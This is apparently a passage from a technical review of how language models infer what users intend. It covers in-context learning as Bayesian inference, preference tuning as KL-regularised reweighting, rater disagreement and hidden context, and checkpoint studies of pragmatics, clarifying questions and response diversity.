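*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea to explain *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists like this.

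In their theory, every training document has a hidden *concept* θ, which comes from a prior p(θ) and governs how the document proceeds. In a short biography, for example, a name leads to a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction for a new prompt is then

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

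which is the same average as before, taken over concepts. Xie and colleagues prove that as the number of examples in the prompt grows, the most probable output becomes the best possible answer for the concept behind the prompt.

The proof requires strong assumptions:

- The model fits the distribution of its training text exactly.
- Each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits words as it goes.
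- The prompt's concept is one of those behind the training documents, and the prior excludes none of them.
- The separator between examples is unmistakable and isn't much more likely under one concept than another.
- Each example begins roughly as text after a separator normally would.
- Nothing in the prompt is impossible under its concept.
- The examples distinguish the right concept from the others by more than the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together.

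Real text doesn't meet these conditions, so Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Small networks learned from examples in the prompt, and learned better when the examples were longer or there were more of them. They failed when the training documents all shared one concept, and when the prompts used concepts missing from training. If the same holds for requests, a model will struggle to recognise an intent that had no counterpart in its training text.

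The theorem covers the situation where the prior matters least. In the earlier case with a prior of 0.03 for a summary, wording that favoured a summary by ten to one raised its probability to only 0.24. Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would raise it from 0.03 to 0.97. A prompt with many examples can overcome almost any prior in this way, but a user who types "give me the short version" provides no examples.

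*A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) restates the theory in terms of intentions and drops the hidden Markov model. A writer picks an intention from a prior and then writes a message to express it. If a reader could recover the intention from the message with probability at least 1 − ε, the probability an ideal model assigns to any reply is within ε of what it would be if the intention were given. With the posterior of 0.71 for a summary, ε is 0.29, so the guarantee is weak for the requests where the prior matters. Jiang argues that ε must be small for any meaningful message, since language would otherwise be useless for communication. That may be true of most sentences, but people also send vague requests and sort out misunderstandings afterwards.

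Other theorists have relaxed more of the original assumptions, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). But real models depart from Bayesian inference in ways that relaxing them doesn't explain. On the artificial documents, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points with the order of the same four examples, though the order of independent examples shouldn't affect a Bayesian's predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models also violate the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data. The theory is best read as describing what training on text prediction pushes a model towards.

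### Text addressed to someone else

Very few of the people who wrote pretraining text were addressing an assistant. In a novel, "give me the short version" comes before a character's reply, and in an interview transcript it comes before the guest's. A base model given the phrase has to infer what kind of document it is in before it can infer whether the phrase asks for a summary or a trimmed text. Its prior therefore covers all the purposes for which people write, of which users' requests to a machine are a small part. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because capturing the statistics of language is a different goal from giving users what they want.

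Even genuine requests in the training text are imperfect evidence of intent. In Jiang's theory, whatever follows a message expresses the same intention as the message, which is reasonable for a document with one author. But when someone posts a question in a forum, another person answers it and has to guess what it meant. A model trained on such exchanges learns how people interpreted requests, including any misreadings they share.

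Instruction tuning uses the same prediction objective as pretraining but on different text, so the relevant frequencies depend on how the people who wrote the example responses interpreted requests. If three quarters of them answered "the short version" with a summary, an ideal model would assign a summary 75% probability. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, propose that models infer the task from the prompt and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data, which in Bayesian terms is a change of prior.

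### Preference tuning as reweighting

In the usual form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model that predicts raters' choices is a *reward model*. It gives each response a score r, and the *Bradley–Terry* model turns the scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

If 70% of raters prefer y₁, its score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

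Developers then adjust the language model π to earn high rewards without straying too far from the original model, π₀. For a given prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the best solution. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so one adds that constraint with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

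r(x, y) − β(log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π gives

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀(y | x) is how often the original model would give response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. The factor exp(r/β) turns the reward into a multiplier. The parameter β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the original model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, so a small β makes the multipliers extreme. The proportionality sign means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

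Suppose a request has two readings, A and B. The original model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, so the odds of A over B start at 1.5. If 70% of raters prefer the answer to A, tuning multiplies those odds by (7/3)^(1/β).

| β | Multiplier on the odds of A | Share of responses that answer A |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 70% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 89% |
| 0.1 | About 4,800 | 99.99% |

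Training does not optimise the model to match the raters' 70%, and when β is small, it turns that modest majority into near-certainty in the model's behaviour. Someone who treated the response rates as beliefs would conclude that the model assigns reading B almost no probability.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They also show that the penalty is necessary because a model that maximised reward alone would always produce the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

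The prior in this analogy is over responses, and it is a prior only relative to tuning, because the original model and the raters have both already taken the user's wording into account. With β = 1, their 60% and 70% combine to 78%, which would be right if the raters' judgements were independent evidence about the user. But both figures may reflect the same reading of the same words, in which case tuning counts those words twice.

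The split among raters was also useful information, because it suggested the request was ambiguous. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, developers should train a model to have accurate probabilities and apply preferences afterwards, because building preferences into training can permanently discard information. A system that still had the 60–40 split could use it to decide whether to ask the user what they meant. Gans adds that building preferences into training can be better when people find it too much effort to act on raw probabilities.

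### How closely real tuning follows the formula

The formula describes the best solution, which actual training only approximates. Under the formula, a response to which the original model gives zero probability stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it. In practice, training may also fail to reinforce rare responses that raters would like, because the model seldom produces them.

In practice, training can also narrow a model's responses more than one might expect given the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages responses that the original model would rarely give, but hardly discourages dropping responses that it often gave. In the example, a model that always answers A has a divergence of only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. At β = 0.1 the penalty is therefore 0.05, while the expected reward rises by 0.34. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement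 Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to reward maximisation itself, which always pushes towards a single outcome, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully to counteract it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during training and gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β. The formula therefore predicts the direction in which tuning shifts a default reading better than it predicts the size of the shift.

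### Raters guess what users meant

The 70% in the example came from raters, who usually didn't write the request. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the consequences in similar terms. A user with intent m chooses a prompt x. The rater sees only x, infers an intent from it, and judges the responses as someone with that intent would. The rater's judgement therefore combines a guess about the user with an opinion about the responses, and the dataset contains only the final judgement.

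These guesses can determine the outcome because the better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Pitis and colleagues report that raters agree on which of two responses is better only about 65% of the time. If raters split in the same proportion on every question, that rate would mean about 77% prefer one response and 23% prefer the other.

They also derive a limit on the reward model's error. Write Δₘ for how much better one response is than another for a user with intent m, and put hats on the reward model's estimates:

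|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ P(m | x) |Δₘ − Δ̂ₘ| + Σ |Δ̂ₘ| |P(m | x) − P̂(m | x)|

The first sum is the error in judging what suits each intent. The second is the error in judging which intent the user has.

Suppose raters know exactly what suits each kind of user, so the first sum is zero. A summary is better than a trim by 1 for users who want a summary and worse by 1 for those who want a trim. If 30% of users want a summary but raters assume that 70% do, the true advantage of a summary is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, but the reward model learns 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Preference tuning will then push the model towards summaries, which most users don't want, however well raters judge writing.

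Pitis and colleagues recommend stating the context before anyone judges the responses. They built a dataset of over 20,000 paired examples in which changing the context reverses the preference, and found that existing models benefited from the added context but sometimes failed to fully account for it. Developers' instructions to raters can also supply some of the missing context.

Raters may not have a settled view to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot. In one public dataset, the same person rated an identical exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In that exchange, a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. The typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points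 on more than half of the pairs of very similar exchanges they rated. Some of these differences may have been justified, since the exchanges in a pair weren't always identical.

Raters can also be perfectly self-consistent and still judge different things. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Checking whether each rater repeats their own answers won't reveal these differences.

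Preference labels can split 70–30 in favor of the answer to A for different reasons. Perhaps 70% of raters firmly believe that users mean A. Perhaps every rater is unsure and picks A seven times in ten, or perhaps they all agree that the request is ambiguous and most find the answer to A better written. The difference in Bradley–Terry reward is ln(7/3) in each case, and it has the same effect on the model.

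### When raters hold different readings

Disagreement among raters has less obvious effects when there are more than two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects raters' judgements but isn't in the reward model's data. A rater's reading of an ambiguous request is hidden context. The paper proves that, when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores.

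Suppose 40% of raters read a request as A, 35% as B and 25% as C. They rank four answers, one for each reading and a hedged answer that partly covers all three. Every rater puts the answer to their own reading first, the hedged answer second, and either of the other two third with equal probability. An answer gets 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last.

| Answer | Calculation | Average score |
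|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 1 × 2 | 2.0 |
| Best for A | 0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Best for B | 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 0.5 | 1.375 |
| Best for C | 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.5 | 1.125 |

The hedged answer gets the highest reward although it is no rater's first choice. That may well be the right result, since 60% of raters prefer it to the best answer for A. But a model tuned on these comparisons could hedge without representing the three readings, because the reward model learns only that raters like hedged answers.

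The result also depends on which answers raters get to compare. If no one had written the hedged answer, the answer to A would have won. Even with a high reward for hedging, the tuned model may rarely hedge, because the outcome also depends on how often the original model did. Suppose the original model hedges in 1% of its responses and answers A, B and C in 40%, 35% and 24%. Fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to the table and applying the reweighting formula raises hedging to only about 3.5% at β = 0.5, but to nearly 80% at β = 0.1. Two developers could therefore use identical ratings and produce one model that rarely hedges and another that usually does.

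Comparisons also leave out how much each answer matters to the people who want it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students about college, and most of the students who rate it are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant annoys 80% of students, who lose 1 point each, and helps the other 20%, who gain 20 points each. The average gain is 3.2 points per student, but students prefer the answer without the grant by four to one, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefits from comparisons alone. Preference learning does rank answers by average benefit when disagreement affects all of them in the same way, but disagreement over an ambiguous request affects each answer differently.

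As a remedy, they trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. The answers explained only 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate parts, so the method detected that the scores depended on information the model didn't have. It could presumably flag ambiguous requests in the same way, but they didn't test that.

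### The tuned model as a speaker

Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, links preference tuning to the RSA model of conversation. The language model is the speaker here. It has an intention m to fulfil, such as producing a good summary of an article c, and it chooses an output y:

S(y | m, c) ∝ S_base(y | m, c) L(m | y, c)

The speaker is "bounded" because it can't consider everything it might say. Instead, S_base proposes plausible outputs, and L models a listener who judges how well each one conveys the intention. Replacing S_base with the original model and L with exp(r/β) gives the reweighting formula, so the reward model acts as the listener. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) interprets the proposal as a claim that preference tuning gives models something like theory of mind, and *CRAFT* (2026) extends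 the framework to several agents who each have only part of the information.

The formal match is weak evidence for such an ability. Nguyen shows that any language model counts as a bounded pragmatic speaker if it serves as both S_base and L. This amounts to squaring and renormalizing its probabilities, which leaves the most probable output unchanged but turns a 60–40 split into 69–31. Because the description fits every language model, it can't show that tuning taught a particular model to anticipate its readers. Nguyen values the description mainly because it divides a model into parts that researchers can examine and improve separately.

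The framework also starts from a known intention. Nguyen's prompt lists what the output should achieve, whereas a model that receives "give me the short version" must first infer what the user intends. The reward model doesn't infer this either. A complete listener would assign a probability to every intention a response might convey, but the reward model gives only one number for how good the response is. As Nguyen notes, a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether a summary should be shorter or more faithful to the article.

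Nguyen suggests richer feedback, in which the listener reports the intention a response seemed to convey. A rater who wrote "this would suit someone who wants a summary" would provide direct evidence about the link between responses and intents.

### From responses to intents

Preference tuning changes π(y | x), which is a distribution over responses, not intents. Each hypothetical model in this table answers "the short version" with a summary 89% of the time.

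| Probability it gives to the user wanting a summary | Chance of a summary if it takes the user to want one | Chance of a summary if it takes the user to want a trim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 78% |
| 0.20 | 89% | 89% |

The first model assigns a probability to each possible intent, samples one, and acts on it. The second often writes a summary even when it infers that the user wants the text trimmed, perhaps because raters rewarded summaries. The third does not use intent at all.

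The reweighting formula can't distinguish them, because r(x, y) doesn't mention intent. Suppose the original model does choose an intent m with probability q₀(m | x) and then writes a response to suit it. After ideal tuning, the share of responses written for each intent is

q\*(m | x) ∝ q₀(m | x) × average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses written for m

The average includes everything raters reward, including style. Suppose raters are evenly split over whether users want a summary or a trim, but all of them find summaries slightly tidier, which adds 0.2 to the reward for summaries. At β = 0.1, summaries rise from 40% of responses to 83%, even though no rater's view of what users want has changed.

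Uneven answer quality has a similar effect. If answers to A score 0.3 half the time and −0.3 the other half, while answers to B always score 0, the two readings earn the same average reward. At β = 0.1, tuning still shifts an even split to 91% for A, because the formula gives so much weight to A's best answers.

To treat the change as a change in beliefs about intent, one has to assume that each response serves exactly one intent, that the model gives each response as often as it believes in the corresponding intent, and that raters reward nothing except a match with the intent they inferred. Suppose also that the share of raters who prefer the answer to A equals the probability that raters give to reading A. The result is then simple:

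tuned odds = original odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Each of these posterior odds is the product of prior odds and a likelihood ratio, so the same rule combines the priors and the likelihoods separately. If the original model's prior for a trim is 0.8 (odds of 4) and the raters' prior is 0.6 (odds of 1.5), then at β = 0.5 the prior odds combine to 4 × 1.5² = 9. The tuned model therefore behaves as if its prior were 0.9, which is higher than either of the original two.

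The tuned model also responds more strongly to wording. Suppose the original model and the raters both assign "the short version" ten times the probability if the user wants a summary rather than a trim. The tuned model then treats the phrase as a thousand times as likely (10 × 10²) and would return a summary 99% of the time, compared with 71% for the original model. When the wording favours neither intent, the tuned model would return a trim 90% of the time.

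Real ratings almost certainly violate the assumption about what raters reward, and the violation is hard to detect from responses alone. A rating bonus for tidy summaries multiplies the odds of a summary by the same amount however the request is worded, just as a higher prior for summaries would. A researcher could distinguish the two by giving the model a different task that depends on what the user wants, such as predicting which of two finished documents the user will keep. If training changed the model's beliefs about users, that prediction should change too, but it may not if the model only learned to write more summaries.

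## Comparing models before and after tuning

Some developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers can give each copy the same task and see what each stage changed. The copies share an architecture and pretraining text, which removes most of the differences that complicate a comparison of, say, GPT-4 with BlenderBot.

### Better at explaining what a speaker wants

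In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared six open models before tuning, after instruction tuning and after preference tuning. The preference tuning used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Every checkpoint received the same prompt and sampling settings.

Each test item is a short conversation with two possible replies. For example, someone asks a colleague on a Friday evening, "Are you going to the gym?" The colleague either admits to slacking off lately or replies, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker means by one reply and why they might prefer it to the other. Explaining the preference is close to judging likelihood, since it concerns which words someone with a given intent would choose,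 but the model answers in prose.

GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the researchers checked all 1,298 items and kept the 650 they all approved. GPT-4.1 then compared explanations from different stages of the same model and picked the one closer to the reference. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the later stage won.

| Model | Instruction-tuned against base | Preference-tuned against instruction-tuned |
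|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 80.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.4 | 76.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2 | 92.3 |
| OLMoE 7B | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 3 8B | 73.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 3 70B | 61.3 | 90.4 |

Preference tuning helped all six models, and instruction tuning helped all but the 32B model. The Allen Institute for AI did all the tuning, so other developers' recipes might give different results.

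GPT-4.1 also gave a reason for each win. The better explanation might have identified the speaker's goal, explained a device such as irony, or taken account of social roles. Identifying the goal was the most common reason at every stage, and social roles became more common after preference tuning. Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly strengthens a model's grasp of what speakers are trying to do, but their main example is weak evidence for this. Two thirds of the instruction-tuned 32B model's wins were for identifying the goal, yet that model lost most of its comparisons with its own base version. The task also asks for the speaker's intention, so a better answer will usually identify the goal better.

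The judge's choices of winner are more trustworthy than its reasons for them. Two people rated 150 of the same pairs, and their agreement with GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they scored single explanations out of ten, their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.85 for base and instruction-tuned models but only 0.65 for preference-tuned ones. People and model judges may also both favor long, polished explanations, which tuned models are better at writing. Because GPT-4o wrote the references, a model that writes like a commercial assistant may have an advantage regardless of how well it interpreted the conversation.

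A test with fixed answers avoids these problems. On the yes-or-no implicatures that Ruis and colleagues used, the three OLMo 2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5% without examples, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3. A model can therefore do fairly well without instruction tuning. However, OLMo 2's pretraining text may include chatbot conversations, so the models may have learned from instructions before tuning.

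### Early evidence from ambiguous tasks

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used a task that can be scored without a judge. A model sees sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", each labeled X or Y, and must label the next one. The label might depend on whether the sentence mentions an animal or on whether it mentions an outdoor place. One example fits both rules, and further examples gradually rule one out. The paper compared each model with an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses until the examples identify the rule and makes no mistakes afterwards.

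All the models fell short of the ideal learner. At the largest size, OpenAI's models trained with human feedback outperformed its plain language models, and the best of them outperformed the human participants. At a smaller size, human-feedback training made performance worse. OpenAI had not released the training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from the effect of the example responses.

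Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data happened to include ambiguous tasks. To check, they fine-tuned the largest plain model on 272 ambiguous examples from four tasks and tested it on two others. It performed as well as the best feedback-trained model. Fine-tuning on unambiguous versions of the same examples didn't help. Practice at resolving ambiguity may therefore explain the gain they first saw in the feedback-trained models, regardless of whether people or a model rated the responses.

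People also had a prior that the models lacked. When the instructions didn't reveal which feature mattered, people still got every item right if that feature was negation, apparently because they assumed that a "not" was there for a reason.

Yu and colleagues tested a checkpoint after each stage of tuning, which this early comparison did not do. But neither test lets the model ask what the speaker or task-setter meant.

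### Less inclined to check

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues counted three things people do to make sure they understand each other. A *clarifying question* checks what the other person meant. A *follow-up question* asks for more about something already understood. An *acknowledgement*, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. After checking GPT-4's labels against their own, they used it to classify the messages. They compared how often people and models used each act and whether they used it at the same points.

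GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of people's messages were follow-up questions, compared with 11% of the model's. Clarifying questions made up only 3% of people's messages there and none of the model's. The model agreed poorly with people on where to use the acts. Two counsellors who independently continued the same conversations agreed only moderately with each other, so a model can't be expected to match one person's choices closely.

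To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B themselves and saved ten checkpoints during each stage. Agreement with people showed no trend during instruction tuning and fell steadily during DPO. They began DPO from the checkpoint with the highest agreement, so a small initial drop was likely by chance, but chance wouldn't explain the steady decline. The same thing happened in a set of Llama 7B models that another team trained on human feedback. The table shows the percentage of those models' messages in the emotional support conversations that contained each act. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model.

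| | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Base model | 15.6 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | 15.2 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Then tuned with DPO | 11.2 | 16.1 | 2.1 |
| Then tuned with PPO | 12.1 | 14.1 | 2.6 |

Follow-up questions showed the clearest drop. Clarifying questions were slightly more common after PPO, but they were so rare that the small differences mean little. In the Mistral experiment, acknowledgements became more frequent after DPO. The most consistent effect of preference tuning was that models in both sets agreed less with people about when to use each of the three acts.

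The preference data are consistent with this. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for the Mistral model, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Prompting GPT-3.5 to use the three acts carefully didn't solve the problem, because follow-up questions then rose to 42% of its messages, well above the human rate.

### How one rating can teach both

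Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, suggest two reasons why tuning discourages questions. Raters usually judge a single response, so they never see the better answer that a question would have led to. They may also have different beliefs from users about what a request means. (By "conversational prior" they mean how often a model answers, hedges or asks. That is a policy over responses, not a prior over intent.)

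A model that infers users' intent more accurately has less need to ask what they mean, so some decline in clarifying questions after tuning could be a sign of progress.

Ratings can also suppress questions that are worth asking. Suppose 100 raters see a request for "the short version", and 71 of them take it to mean a summary. They choose between a summary and the question "Do you want a summary or a light trim?" The 71 pick the summary they expected, and the other 29 pick the question. By the reweighting formula with β = 0.5, a model that asked 20% of the time before tuning and otherwise wrote a summary will ask 4% of the time afterward. If being asked is a tenth as bad for users as getting the wrong output, they would be better off on average with the question, because the summary is wrong for 29% of them. Training on these ratings correctly makes the model treat a summary as the more likely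 reading, but it also wrongly discourages the model from checking.

The evidence for the two effects comes from different experiments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how often their models asked questions, and Shaikh and colleagues didn't test how well their models interpreted people. The two effects plausibly occur together, but measuring both on the same checkpoints would test this much better.

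### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, changed the ratings so that a clarifying question is judged by the answers it leads to. They used factual questions to which several people had given different valid answers, and treated each answer as the one a simulated user wanted. If the model asks a clarifying question, each user replies and the model answers again. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who then get the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score is the share of users it satisfies immediately, and ties go to the direct answer.

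In the example above, the question would score 1 and the summary 0.71, so the question would now win. The method of combining users' scores matters as much as the extra turn. If each user voted separately and chose the direct answer whenever both options satisfied them, the summary would still win by 71 votes to 29.

In one experiment, the models always asked a question, and the researchers varied only how they ranked the candidate questions for DPO. One ranking came from an existing reward model trained on single-turn preferences, and the other came from users' final answers. The table shows F1, which measures how well the models' answers matched the ones users wanted.

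| Ranking of questions | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Users' final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The gain may not come entirely from looking ahead, because the reward model was general-purpose, while the other ranking used the correct answers to this type of question.

A second experiment let the models choose whether to ask a clarifying question. After instruction tuning, Llama 2 asked about 12% of the time, Llama 3 40% and Gemma 43%. DPO with the new ratings raised these figures to 56%, 57% and 61%, and answers improved for all three. This shows that preference tuning can make models ask more often. But the experiment didn't include models trained on single-turn ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the later turns.

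The extra questions weren't well targeted. Llama 2's decisions to ask matched human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It did better at answering directly when it already had the right answer. The simulated users may also have been too helpful. When Llama 2 always asked, its F1 on *unambiguous* questions was 38.3, compared with 25.4 when it answered directly. The users' replies must have hinted at the answer as well as clarifying what they meant, even though Zhang and colleagues had removed replies that stated the answer outright.

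### Fewer kinds of answer

Tuning can also make a model's responses less varied. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) followed OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 through four checkpoints on 15 tasks such as picking a random digit. They introduced each task in 100 ways, from formal to playful. The base models' most likely numbers depended heavily on the phrasing. After instruction tuning, nearly all the phrasings produced the same distribution, which closely resembled the base model's distribution for one particular phrasing. Later stages mostly concentrated probability on numbers that were already likely.

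Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning can move them towards the right amount of variety in both cases.

With preference tuning, one might blame the widespread use of text written by other models. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, ruled this out by using only answers that people had written and voted on, from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They trained two chat models on the same answers with different weights. If sᵢ is an answer's standardised score among the answers to its question, its weight was

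wᵢ = exp(λsᵢ) / Σ exp(λsⱼ)

Every answer counts equally when λ = 0, while λ = 1 gives three answers with evenly spaced scores weights of about 72%, 21% and 6%.

Compared with equal weighting, training with λ = 1 made the models better at telling which answers people would prefer, but worse at predicting new answers that people had written. This held for both models on both websites. Favouring *unpopular* answers (λ = −1) also made the predictions worse, as did shuffling the weights at random in all 40 runs. Unequal weighting therefore makes the predictions worse, whichever answers it favours. For example, if half the people who are asked for "the short version" trim the text and half summarise it, weighting their answers unequally will misrepresent that split.

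The effect of DPO also depends on the starting model. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to models they had first fitted to human answers, the models' responses moved away from people's in all four cases. When they applied it directly to the chat models, responses moved closer to people's in three of the four, presumably because the preference pairs were also examples of human writing. Commercial developers often have raters compare model-written responses, which wouldn't give the model examples of human writing.

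Raters' preferences may narrow the range of responses further. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that raters tend to favour text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct responses. A reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would still have this *typicality bias*.

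The reweighting formula shows how much such a bias could matter. Suppose raters have no view about which of two readings is right and reward only typicality, so that r(x, y) = t log π₀(y | x). The tuned model is then

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + t/β)

With β = 0.1 and t = 0.5, a 60–40 split between two responses becomes 92–8. The model would then default to the more common reading almost every time, though nobody had judged that reading more likely to be what the user meant.

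### Whether beliefs narrow as well

Narrower responses don't by themselves imply narrower beliefs about intent. In the random-digit example, all 100 phrasings express the same request, so a model that treats them alike has arguably interpreted the request better than the base model did. It still favours some digits over others, but that is an error in the response, not in the interpretation. A researcher who measured only the loss of variety would miss the improvement in interpretation.

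A tuned model may also retain alternatives that it rarely produces. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a method for recovering them. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on questions with many valid answers and found it no better overall than asking for all the answers, so the stated probabilities may not be what helps. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 87% with the probabilities and 93% without them. Either way, the model could list far more than it would give in a single response. If the same is true of interpretations, a model that always returns a summary could still be able to identify a trim as what some users want.

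Tuning could also narrow a model's beliefs. Zhang, Knox and Choi cite evidence that base models' probabilities usually match how often they are right, but match less well after human-feedback training. However, preference tuning directly changes these answer probabilities, so they are a poor guide to what the tuned model would predict about users. A better test would be to have each checkpoint predict what users want, as in the earlier example of two finished documents.

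Another approach is to fit a model of the speaker whose parameters represent different motives. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, by Murthy and colleagues, does this for politeness. The language model is told how many stars a taster would give someone's cake, then chooses which of eight phrases the taster would say when the person asks how it tasted. People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to say things like "not amazing". Fitting an extended RSA model to the language model's choices gives an estimated weight for each of three motives: being informative, being kind and appearing to be a certain kind of person.

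Murthy and colleagues tracked these weights during preference tuning for every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), two feedback datasets and two methods (DPO and PPO). The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Tuning on HH-RLHF, a human-feedback dataset that emphasises harmlessness, gave more weight to kindness than tuning on UltraFeedback. But the starting model had a larger effect than the dataset or the method, and Qwen remained more informative than Llama. The researchers attribute this partly to pretraining. But both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the difference could equally come from their developers' earlier tuning.

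These weights describe how a model responds, but they are consistent with more than one explanation of what it assumes about users. A model that calls a bad cake "not amazing" may assume that people who ask about their baking want reassurance, or it may have learned to give gentle answers regardless of what they want. The task specifies what the taster thinks of the cake but not what the baker hopes to hear, so the fitted weights can't distinguish between these explanations.

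## What models represent about their users

A model's answers often fit more than one assumption about its user, so some researchers look for those assumptions inside the network. Most look for traits such as age or gender, because these are easier to label than what the user wants.

### Decoding information and using it

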